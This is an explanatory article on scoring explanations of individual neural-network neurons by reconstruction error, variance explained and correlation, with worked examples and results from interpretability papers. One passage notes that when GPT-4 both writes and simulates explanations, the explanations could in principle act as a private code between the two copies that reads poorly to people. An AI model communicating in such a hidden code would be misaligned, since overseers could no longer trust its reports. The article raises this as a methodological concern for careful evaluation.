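# Reconstruction error as a measure of how well a neuron is understood

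## What is measured when an explanation of a neuron is scored by its error?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Reading the weights tells us almost nothing about how the network recognises a dog or finishes a sentence, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. One of the field's oldest projects is to give each neuron, the smallest unit of a network, a short explanation in human terms, such as "active for dogs" or "active for snow".

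Plausible explanations of a neuron are easy to produce, so they need a score, and reconstruction error is one option. Researchers use the explanation to predict the neuron's output on many inputs, compare the predictions with the real outputs, and average the squared differences. A very small average can suggest that little about the neuron remains unknown, but whether it supports that conclusion depends on what goes into the average.

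### Neurons, activations and concepts

A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, calculate one by hand. Their neuron receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer before it, multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A last step replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. A different picture or sentence would send the neuron different numbers and produce a different activation. Later layers take the activation as one of their inputs.

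Image networks often contain channels, which apply the same small weighted sum at every position of the picture and produce a grid of numbers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, average the grid into one number and treat the channel as a neuron. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the network does this averaging itself, so the simplification loses nothing there. In earlier layers, averaging discards where in the picture the channel was active.

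To explain a neuron, researchers first record its activations on a set of inputs called the probing dataset. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Oikarinen and Weng use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They fit explanations on 70% of these, tune on 10% and score on the remaining 10,000, so that an explanation cannot score well just by fitting quirks of the images used to produce it.

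An explanation also needs a concept set, which is the list of concepts it may use. A concept is a human-readable property, such as "dog", with a score for how strongly each input has it. People can provide the scores by labelling the pictures, or a second network can estimate the probability that a picture shows a dog. In one variant, Oikarinen and Weng pooled the class names of the dataset, the labels of an older image collection and 6,800 English nouns, then dropped the words that hardly fitted any picture.

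*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units people have no word for. The narrower sense is the right one for scoring, because an explanation can only contain what somebody can write down. But no concept set is guaranteed to include the features the model uses. These are properties the network computes with, so changing one changes the neuron or what later layers do with the neuron.

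Many neurons do not match a single concept. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Oikarinen and Weng show one in ResNet-50 that activates most strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dogs. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if intervening on it also affects what the model does with each thing it responds to. A popular explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. The survey still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models. It also cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition.

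If single neurons are the wrong unit, researchers can look for better ones with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small, separate network is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries, called latents, of a large learned dictionary. Its training objective includes the same squared error, computed over the whole layer instead of one neuron.

All of this concerns when a neuron is active. To test whether that activity affects the model's output, researchers use ablation. They replace the neuron's activation, for instance with 0 or with its mean, and measure how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which switching off a single "snow" unit in a network that classifies scenes lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

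### From labels to predictions

The early way to explain a neuron was to find the input that activates it most. Feucht and Bau trace the method to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who started from an arbitrary image and altered it step by step to raise the activation. A person then looked at the result and decided what it showed.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which most objects, parts and materials are labelled down to the pixel. For each neuron, they treated the 0.5% of positions across all images with the highest activations as "on" and the rest as "off". They then scored how well the "on" regions matched the regions people had marked for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. The best-scoring concept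 became the neuron's label if its IoU exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. Even so, among the neurons that raters could interpret in one early image network, they accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer, though only 37% in the first.

The same paper gives a reason to study single neurons. When Bau and colleagues mixed a layer's neurons together by a random rotation, which leaves the layer's information intact, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network at least, individual neurons matched human concepts much more often than arbitrary mixtures of neurons did. Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores depend on the list of concepts, so a neuron that matches an understandable concept missing from Broden gets a poor score.

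A single label is often too crude. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the on/off regions and the IoU score but allowed labels joined by AND, OR and NOT. One neuron that *Network Dissection* would label "bullring" covered sports grounds other than football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 with one label to 0.17 with ten. The average IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas also read the explanations of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 69% of them to be meaningful combinations and 31% polysemantic.

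Both methods discard most of what a neuron does. They treat an activation just above the threshold the same as one far above it, and they treat everything below the threshold as inactive. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, moved to predicting the activation itself. GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the scoring. In a step called simulation, a language model receives only the explanation and a new text, and it predicts the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). The score was mostly the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI's announcement of the same title put the number of neurons at 307,200. A little over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority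 scored poorly.

A year later, Oikarinen and Weng applied simulation to image networks. Their linear explanations predict a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with weights that minimise the squared error. Explanations have commonly been scored by prediction since then. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) rewrote the scoring methods of 19 studies as formulas over two lists of numbers, the neuron's activations and the concept's scores on the same inputs. They define the goal of such an explanation as a human-interpretable approximation of the function from input to activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) replaces the simulating model with human raters, at a cost of about $2,160 instead of the roughly $90,000 a straightforward comparison would have cost. The score is still a correlation, and linear explanations scored best overall.

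### Error, variance and correlation

Write $a_i$ for the neuron's activation on input $i$, $p_i$ for the predicted activation, and $N$ for the number of inputs. The reconstruction error is the mean squared error

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - p_i)^2 .$$

Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, and it gives large errors more weight, so one error of 2 adds as much to the total as four errors of 1.

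The error means very little by itself. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 10 of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. Someone who knows nothing about the neuron and always predicts 0 is wrong by 1 on ten inputs, so their mean squared error is 10/1,000 = 0.01. That looks excellent, even though the prediction explains nothing. The error also depends on the scale of the neuron's output. If another neuron behaves identically but outputs 100 instead of 1, always predicting 0 gives an error of 100.

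The remedy is to divide by the error of a sensible know-nothing guess. The best constant guess is the neuron's mean activation, $\bar a$, and its mean squared error is by definition the variance of the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(a)}, \qquad \text{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - \bar a)^2 .$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect prediction, 1 means no better than always predicting the mean, and anything above 1 is worse. Variance explained is one minus the FVU. For the rare neuron, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so always predicting 0 has an FVU of 0.01/0.0099, or about 1.01. This prediction looks accurate if judged by its raw error of 0.01, but its FVU is slightly worse than that of predicting the mean. The FVU also stays the same if the neuron's scale changes.

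A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues illustrates the arithmetic of squared error, though they use it to compare other scores. The probing dataset has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron outputs 1 on the three pets and 0 on the others, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25.

| Explanation | Predicted activations | Error | FVU | Correlation | FVU after best rescaling |
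|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | undefined | 1.00 |

The older method, which checks whether a neuron's strongest inputs fit the label, would give "animal" a perfect score because all three pictures that activate the neuron show animals. Squared error ranks "animal" last because it also counts the three pictures that don't activate the neuron.

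The last column gives the FVU after replacing each prediction $p_i$ with $c\,p_i + d$, using the $c$ and $d$ that minimize the error. This adjustment seems fair because a concept score of 1 for "dog" means that a dog is certainly present, but does not specify how high the neuron's activation should be, or what it should be when no dog is present. For "dog", the best fit predicts 1 on dogs and 0.25 on everything else, which lowers the FVU from 0.67 to 0.50.

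That best value has a simple link to the correlation. Whatever $c$ is, the best $d$ makes the average prediction equal the average activation. The error that is left is

$$\text{Var}(a) - 2c\,\text{Cov}(a,p) + c^2\,\text{Var}(p),$$

where the covariance $\text{Cov}(a,p)$ measures how far activation and prediction rise and fall together. This is a parabola in $c$ with its lowest point at $c = \text{Cov}(a,p)/\text{Var}(p)$. Putting that value in and dividing by $\text{Var}(a)$ gives

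$$\text{FVU} = 1 - \frac{\text{Cov}(a,p)^2}{\text{Var}(a)\,\text{Var}(p)} = 1 - r^2,$$

since the correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. So after the best rescaling, variance explained is the squared correlation. Without the rescaling the FVU can only be higher, and a prediction with a respectable correlation may still have an FVU above 1, as "cat" does in the table.

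With the best rescaling for each neuron, the fraction of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a moderate correlation leaves most of the variance unexplained. On ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng report an average correlation of 0.377 for their better variant of linear explanations, against 0.124 for *Network Dissection* labels under the same simulation. Squared, these are about 14% and 1.5%. The newer method therefore explains about nine times as much variance, but still only a small part of the total. Because the correlations are averaged over many neurons, and the average of the squares is never below the square of the average, the average variance explained by the newer method is at least 14%. The threshold of 0.8 in OpenAI's announcement corresponds to 64%. To reach 95%, an explanation needs a correlation of about 0.975.

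Neuroscientists use the same quantity for models of biological neurons. But Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, point out that a biological neuron's response varies from trial to trial, which lowers the correlation even for a model that captures the neuron's tuning perfectly. An artificial neuron normally gives the same activation each time it receives the same input, so this kind of noise can't account for the missing 86%.

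The score also depends heavily on the probing dataset. Suppose an explanation of the rare neuron correctly predicts 1 on all ten active inputs and wrongly predicts 1 on ten others. Over the 1,000 inputs its FVU is 1.01, the same as that of the empty prediction, or about 0.51 after the best rescaling. The same explanation of the same neuron could instead be scored on a smaller set, made up of the ten active inputs and ten silent ones drawn at random. Most such draws contain none of the ten false alarms, and the FVU averages about 0.02.

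The choice of inputs matters in practice because testing an explanation on a large random sample takes a lot of compute when neurons are rarely active. Atkinson and Feucht recount that Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which looked considerably better than the scores on random texts alone. Accordingly, OpenAI claimed that the explanations of the 1,000 well-explained neurons account for most of their "top-activating behavior". A statement such as "this explanation has an FVU of 0.05" is incomplete without the inputs on which the FVU was measured.

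### Three questions about a neuron

Understanding a neuron can mean knowing which inputs activate it and how strongly, which features the model computes its activation from, or what later layers do with that activation. People tend to treat these as the same thing, although knowing one doesn't necessarily tell you the others.

Reconstruction error measures how well an explanation predicts which inputs activate the neuron. Its formula uses only the real and predicted activations, so replacing the network with a table of its recorded activations would give the same error. Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly limit their framework to what they call input-based explanations and exclude output-based ones, which concern a neuron's effects.

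A low error does not show which features the network uses to compute the activation. Suppose that in the six-picture example the dogs and the cat wear collars, the other animals do not, and the network computes the neuron from collars. The activations would be the same, so "pet" would still have an error of zero. "Pet" would then be a stand-in concept, one that predicts the neuron only because it tends to occur together with a feature the model uses. A similar case appears in the work on logical labels, where the search by Mu and Andreas returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for one neuron. They read the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, a property for which Broden has no label. OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that its own explanations describe a correlation and leave out the mechanism that produces the activation, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on texts unlike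 those in the test.

OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Later layers might use it to start the next word with a capital letter or to keep count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would predict the activations equally well in both cases.

The ablation score comes closer to answering this last question. To compute it, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, measure how much the model's output changes, divide by the change from using the mean activation instead, and subtract the ratio from one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than using the mean. The score closely resembles variance explained, which also uses the mean as its baseline, but it weights errors by their effect on the network's output instead of their size at the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard of the two methods that Bills and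 colleagues used. It takes a lot of computation, and the 2023 work relied mostly on the correlation.

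## Why is a lower error taken to mean a more complete understanding?

If an explanation exactly predicts a neuron's activation on every input in the probing dataset, it accounts for which of those inputs activate the neuron and how strongly, so a second explanation of the same responses would add nothing. A label that describes only the inputs with the strongest activations covers much less, although it looks just as good to someone who checks only those inputs.

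A hypothetical neuron outputs 4 on 10 pictures of snow, 1 on 100 pictures of dogs and 0 on 890 other pictures. The label "snow" fits the ten pictures with the strongest responses, but it misses the dogs, so as a prediction for all 1,000 pictures it leaves an FVU of 0.37 even after the best rescaling. The explanation "4 × snow + 1 × dog" has an FVU of 0. The error falls because the second explanation also covers the response to dogs, and this is why people treat a lower error as a more complete understanding.

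Checking a label against the strongest inputs also favours labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for the neuron that is active for pets. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check measures only recall, the share of the neuron's active inputs on which the concept is present. They devised two tests for such scores. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels where the concept is absent, which makes it too broad. A sound score should drop in both tests, but only five of the 18 they tried did, including correlation and IoU.

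The variance explained after the best rescaling equals the squared correlation, so it also drops. For a neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, deleting half the labels or doubling their number raises the FVU of a perfect explanation from 0 to about 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

### Predicting activations from a sentence

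Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this kind of prediction for language models in 2023. Atkinson and Feucht recount that Bills's team ran GPT-2 XL, the network under study, on 50,000 texts and recorded its activations. The team then gave GPT-4 some of the texts that most activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 received five excerpts of 64 tokens each.

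For the simulation, a second copy of GPT-4 predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token of a new excerpt. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so the two don't have to be on the same scale. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2.5 and 0, a prediction of 0, 0, 10 and 0 gets the full score of 1.

The test is demanding because the simulator's only information about the neuron is one short text. If that text is vague or wrong, the simulator has little else to base its predictions on. However, the explainer and the simulator were the same model, so an explanation could in principle work as a private code between the two copies, telling a person very little but still letting the simulator predict well. Bills and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the explanations, and people preferred the ones that scored higher.

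Other results suggest that better explanations get higher scores. OpenAI reports that more capable explainers got higher average scores, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its explanations. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

Most of the scores were low. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. When Bills and colleagues searched for weighted mixtures of that layer's neurons that were easy to explain, the average reached 0.718. That figure is inflated because the search optimised the score itself, but it shows that the explainer and the simulator could produce high scores for units that were easy enough to explain.

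Even the explanations with the best scores made many wrong predictions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% of neurons, reading each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would be active, and found that 36% of the predicted activations did not occur (a precision of 0.64). Bills and colleagues had scored each explanation on only five to ten new excerpts, a small sample for estimating how often an explanation is wrong on ordinary text.

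### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs?

A few selected excerpts might still be enough to understand a neuron if its strongest activations accounted for nearly all of its effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to 0, ran the ImageNet validation images through the altered network, and measured the change for each image.

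Let $r_i$ be 1 if the intact network classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Let $L_i$ be its loss on that image, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Write $r'_i$ and $L'_i$ for the same quantities without the neuron. The neuron's impact on the image is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r_i - r'_i}{\sum_j r_j} + \frac{L'_i - L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\right).$$

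A positive impact means the neuron helps. Suppose the intact network gets 800 of 1,000 images right and its losses add up to 1,000. Without the neuron, the network misclassifies one of those 800 images, and the loss on that image rises by 0.5. The neuron's impact on that image is (1/800 + 0.5/1,000)/2 = 0.000875. On another image, the network still picks the correct class but the loss rises by 0.02, so the impact is only 0.00001.

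Oikarinen and Weng then sort the images from the highest activation to the lowest. Top Impact is the share of the total effect that falls on the first part of this list:

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|I_i|}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of images included, and the absolute values mean that both helpful and harmful effects count. If every image mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages over ResNet-50's neurons were as follows.

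| Strongest images included | Number of images | First layer | Last block | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The strongest 0.2% of images account for more than seven times as much of the effect as their number alone would suggest, but they are so few that over 98% of the effect comes from the other images. Two of the methods that Oikarinen and Weng compare use only images from this small group. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions, uses the 15 strongest images, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to words with the image-and-text network CLIP, uses the strongest 100.

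The figures may overstate the problem, because setting a neuron to 0 removes its average output as well as its response to the particular picture. A neuron with the same output for every picture would have no response to explain, but removing it could still change the loss on all of them, and its top 10% of images would account for about 10% of the effect. Replacing the activation with its mean would have removed only the response to the particular picture. Still, the correction would have to be very large for 100 images out of 50,000 to be sufficient.

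Top Impact gives a reason to score an explanation on all inputs, but not to use squared error in particular. Squared error weights each image according to the size of the mistake at the neuron, regardless of how that mistake affects the network's answer.

### Building a linear explanation

Oikarinen and Weng designed their linear explanations to cover the whole range of activations. They begin with a concept matrix, a table with one row per image and one column per concept, where the entry $C_{ij}$ estimates the probability that image $i$ shows concept $j$. In the variant LE(Label), the entries are the dataset's class labels, with broader categories added for some datasets. In LE(SigLIP), they come from SigLIP, a network that rates how well an image and a phrase match. Oikarinen and Weng convert this rating into a probability using a curve whose two parameters they fit to ImageNet's labels.

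Next they look for weights $w_j$ that predict the activation as the sum $p_i = \sum_j w_j C_{ij}$. (A constant may be added, but it has no effect on the correlation.) The weights minimise

$$\sum_i (a_i - p_i)^2 + \lambda\left(0.99\sum_j |w_j| + 0.005\sum_j w_j^2\right).$$

The sum on the left is the reconstruction error multiplied by the number of images. The rest is a penalty on the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty on $|w_j|$ removes concepts by setting their weights to 0. If the concepts didn't overlap and all varied equally, it would move every weight towards 0 by the same amount, stopping at 0. If that amount were 0.1, a weight of 0.5 would become 0.4 and a weight of 0.05 would become 0.

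A greedy search shortens the list further, because the penalty alone did not reliably reduce it to about five concepts. The search takes the ten concepts with the largest weights, fits a tiny model with each one alone, and keeps the concept whose predictions correlate best with the neuron on the validation images. It then tries ten candidates again, fitting each together with the concepts already chosen, and repeats this until it has ten concepts or no candidate raises the correlation by at least 0.02. The tiny models minimise squared error without a penalty, so the final weights are not pulled towards 0.

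The test uses 10,000 images that were not used in the fitting. A different and more powerful SigLIP model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in an image, and the weighted sum of these estimates is the predicted activation. Changing the model matters because if the first SigLIP model labeled every white background as snow, it could produce an explanation that works only with a model that makes the same error.

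Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, the polysemantic neuron mentioned earlier, illustrates the benefit. Its LE(Label) explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". To see what the neuron does at lower activations, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from 0 to its maximum into eight equal bands and plotted which classes made up each. Snow and skiing fill the high bands, but lower bands include dogs and similar animals, which the older methods missed by describing only the snow.

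The invented neuron at the start of this section had the same structure, and "dog" was correct because the example was built that way. For neuron 136, the chart shows only what the pictures contain. ImageNet includes photographs of dog sleds, so the network might be detecting dogs here, or something that many dog pictures share with winter scenes.

### The scores, and how much depends on the simulator

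Across five networks, linear explanations predicted neurons in the second-to-last layer much better than CLIP-Dissect did.

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | LE(Label) | LE(SigLIP) | LE(SigLIP) squared | Concepts per LE(SigLIP) explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 | 14% | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 | 19% | 4.25 |
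| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 | 25% | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 | 12% | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 | 5% | 1.51 |

The averages hide large differences between neurons. In the vision transformers (ViTs), some neurons had correlations above 0.9 with very short explanations, while others could not be explained at all. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that explanations for these networks are so short on average because some neurons need only one concept and adding concepts doesn't help with the others. Scores are also lower in earlier layers, falling to 0.231 in the first block of ResNet-50, partly because a single number per image doesn't record where in the image the neuron was active.

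Both the explainer and the simulator of LE(SigLIP) belong to the SigLIP family, so Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with CLIP as the simulator. On ResNet-50, LE(SigLIP) fell from 0.377 to 0.296, LE(Label) from 0.292 to 0.255, and CLIP-Dissect from 0.187 to 0.173. Linear explanations kept a smaller lead, so using an explainer and simulator from the same family had helped. All the scores fell, probably because CLIP is a weaker simulator. The variance explained by LE(SigLIP) dropped from 14% to 9% although neither the neurons nor the explanations had changed, so the error depends partly on the person or model using the explanation.

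### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, tests more methods with the same SigLIP simulation. It also limits linear explanations to one concept, for a fairer comparison with single labels. On ResNet-50, the one-concept version scored 0.241, against 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect. Choosing a better single concept thus raises the squared correlation from 3.6% to 5.8%, and adding more concepts raises it to 14%. Using more concepts does not guarantee a good score, since one method that used 15 per neuron reached only 0.151.

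The largest improvement on this measure in 2026 came from splitting neurons into parts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this for each neuron of the image network DINOv2. It takes the inputs that activate a neuron most, groups them by which neurons in the preceding layer drive the activation, and divides the incoming weights among the groups. The parts add up exactly to the weighted sum that the original neuron computes from its inputs, so the network's output stays the same. With one concept per unit, the original neurons scored 10.5 and the parts 34.1, close to the 33.0 of the best sparse autoencoder in the comparison. If these scores are correlations multiplied by 100, as the measure's origin suggests, a single concept explains about 1% of the variance of an average neuron and 12% of an average part.

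Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when both report a correlation for the same layer. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose labels for a neuron, generated pictures of each label, and used the neuron's activations on those pictures to guide the next proposal. Their labels reached a correlation of 0.081 on ResNet-50, well below 0.241, but CLIP-Dissect also scored low in the same test, at 0.033 compared with around 0.19 in Oikarinen and Weng's tests. Zaigrajew and colleagues correlate activations with SigLIP's similarity between picture and label, and average over 100 neurons. Such differences in method can evidently change a score several times over.

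For language models, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from 0.39 to 0.66, far above the 0.147 from 2023. Its method separates a neuron's responses into groups of related meanings, writes an explanation for each group, and rewrites each explanation up to five times to raise its score. But the test conditions are easier, because they cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, use texts that activate those neurons strongly, and score explanations of single groups. The results therefore give little indication of how well anyone can predict an average neuron on ordinary text.

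Simulation is also still used for sparse autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Gemini Flash to predict the activations of latents on the same scale from 0 to 10. It attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline.

### When does a lower error mean a more complete explanation?

A lower error indicates a more complete explanation only if the error is measured on new inputs, the explanation is short, the concept scores agree with human judgement, and the concept set contains the relevant features.

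Explanations need to be tested on new inputs because a large enough list of concepts can fit any training data. LE(SigLIP) draws on 8,438 concepts and trains on 35,000 images. Even if none of the concepts were related to the neuron, an ordinary least-squares fit using all of them would be expected to explain about 8,438/34,999, or 24%, of the variance on the training images. That is more than the 14% that the real explanations achieve on new images, where the unrelated concepts would do worse than predicting the mean. Oikarinen and Weng guard against this by using a separate test set, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the same in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

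An explanation can have a low error on a test set and still be too long to understand. A weighted sum of 500 concepts might predict new activations very well, but a person who read it would learn almost nothing. Oikarinen and Weng chose the limit of ten concepts and the threshold of 0.02, which keep the explanations short. A looser threshold would lower the error but lengthen the explanations. Comparing two errors therefore shows which explanation is more complete for its size only if the explanations are about equally long.

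The concept scores have to match what people understand by the words, since otherwise a low error shows only that one network can predict another. The evidence that they match is moderately good. In the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues asked people which pictures showed the concept, for 100 neurons in each of two networks. On ResNet-50, one-concept linear explanations still came first, with a score of 0.178 based on the ratings alone, while a method based on a language model moved from fourth of five to second. Raters made mistakes in about 13% of their judgements in a pilot test, which probably lowered all the scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a later study, uses one Gemma model as both explainer and simulator for a sparse autoencoder trained on an image network, so a misunderstanding in the explanation could go unnoticed.

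The method assumes that the concept set contains the relevant features and does not test this. An incomplete set can raise the error. Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods restricted to Broden's labels did poorly on ImageNet networks because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average 25% of the concepts they found were missing from predefined vocabularies. Oikarinen and Weng compared three concept sets, but judged them by the correlations they produced.

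A low error does not prove that the list of concepts included the right one. If the network computes a neuron's activation from a property that is not on the list, the regression gives weight to listed concepts that correlate with it, and the error rises only to the extent that those concepts fail to predict the property on the test images.

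## Which mistakes can a good average error hide?

Even if the concept set names every feature the neuron responds to, an explanation built from it can leave out most of the inputs that activate the neuron and still get a good score. This can happen because reconstruction error is an average in which some inputs count for far more than others.

### Strong activations outweigh frequent ones

A hypothetical neuron outputs 5 on the 2% of inputs that show a clock, 1 on the 20% that show a fish, and 0 on the other 78%. Its mean activation is 0.02 × 5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.3. The mean of its squared activations is 0.02 × 25 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.7, so its variance is 0.7 − 0.3² = 0.61.

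If the explanation is "clock" alone, the best prediction is 5 on clocks and 0.20/0.98, or about 0.204, on everything else, which is the average activation there. This prediction is exact on clocks, too low by 0.796 on fish and too high by 0.204 on the rest. The reconstruction error is

$$0.20 \times 0.796^2 + 0.78 \times 0.204^2 \approx 0.127 + 0.032 = 0.159.$$

Dividing the error by the variance of 0.61 gives an FVU of 0.26, so "clock" explains 74% of the variance. With "fish" alone, the best prediction is 1 on fish and 0.125 elsewhere. The error is then 0.02 × 4.875² + 0.78 × 0.125², or about 0.488, so "fish" explains only 20%.

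But 20 of every 22 inputs that activate the neuron show a fish, so "clock" misses 91% of them. Its correlation with the neuron is still 0.86, above the 0.8 that only about 1,000 of GPT-2's neurons reached in 2023. The order of the two explanations depends entirely on how one counts:

| Explanation | Variance explained | Reduction in mean absolute error | Active inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 74% | 33% | 9% |
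| fish | 20% | 67% | 91% |
| 5 × clock + 1 × fish | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column uses the size of each error without squaring it, and compares it with the error from always predicting 0. On that measure "fish" is already the better explanation. Squaring reverses the order because it gives more weight to strong activations. Missing an activation of 5 adds 25 times as much squared error as missing an activation of 1, and fish are only ten times as common as clocks.

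The gap widens as the strong response grows. If clocks produced an activation of 20 instead of 5, "clock" would explain 98% of the variance and still miss the same 91% of active inputs. Most people would take the remaining 2% (an FVU of 0.02) to be noise.

The Top Impact figures for ResNet-50 suggest that weak activations are not generally noise to the network, since the strongest 2% of images accounted for only about a tenth of a neuron's effect. Weak activations may still be noise for some neurons.

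Real neurons have many weak responses that their labels don't cover. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) studies 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. Neuron 43 has the label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road. It is active on 95.5% of the pictures that Google returns for that term, but also on 85.0% of pictures without a central reservation. Most of these extra activations are weak. Only 19.7% of the pictures without a central reservation activate the neuron above 40% of its maximum, and only 2.9% above 60%. An activation at a fifth of the maximum adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the sum of squared activations as one at the maximum, so a label can miss many weak activations without raising the average error much.

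Dalal and colleagues mistakenly propose using such percentages as error margins. The neuron labelled "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they infer that when the neuron exceeds this threshold, the label is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is a share of the pictures without a buffet, and the error margin should be a share of the pictures that take the neuron over the threshold. If 1% of all pictures show a buffet and all of those exceed the threshold, then about 12.3% of all pictures are false detections and 1% are correct ones. The label would be wrong in about 92% of the cases where the neuron exceeds the threshold.

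### Do the standard tests of a score catch this?

Oikarinen and colleagues designed their two tests to find scores that fail to detect this kind of mismatch. The missing labels test deletes half of a correct concept's labels, and the extra labels test adds as many false ones. They ran both on neurons from the hidden and final layers of vision and language models, among other units, and counted the neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for over 90% of neurons in both tests, and also for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

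| Score | Missing labels: score falls | Extra labels: score falls | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on a half-strongest, half-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the concept and the neuron agree. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher concept score than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half.

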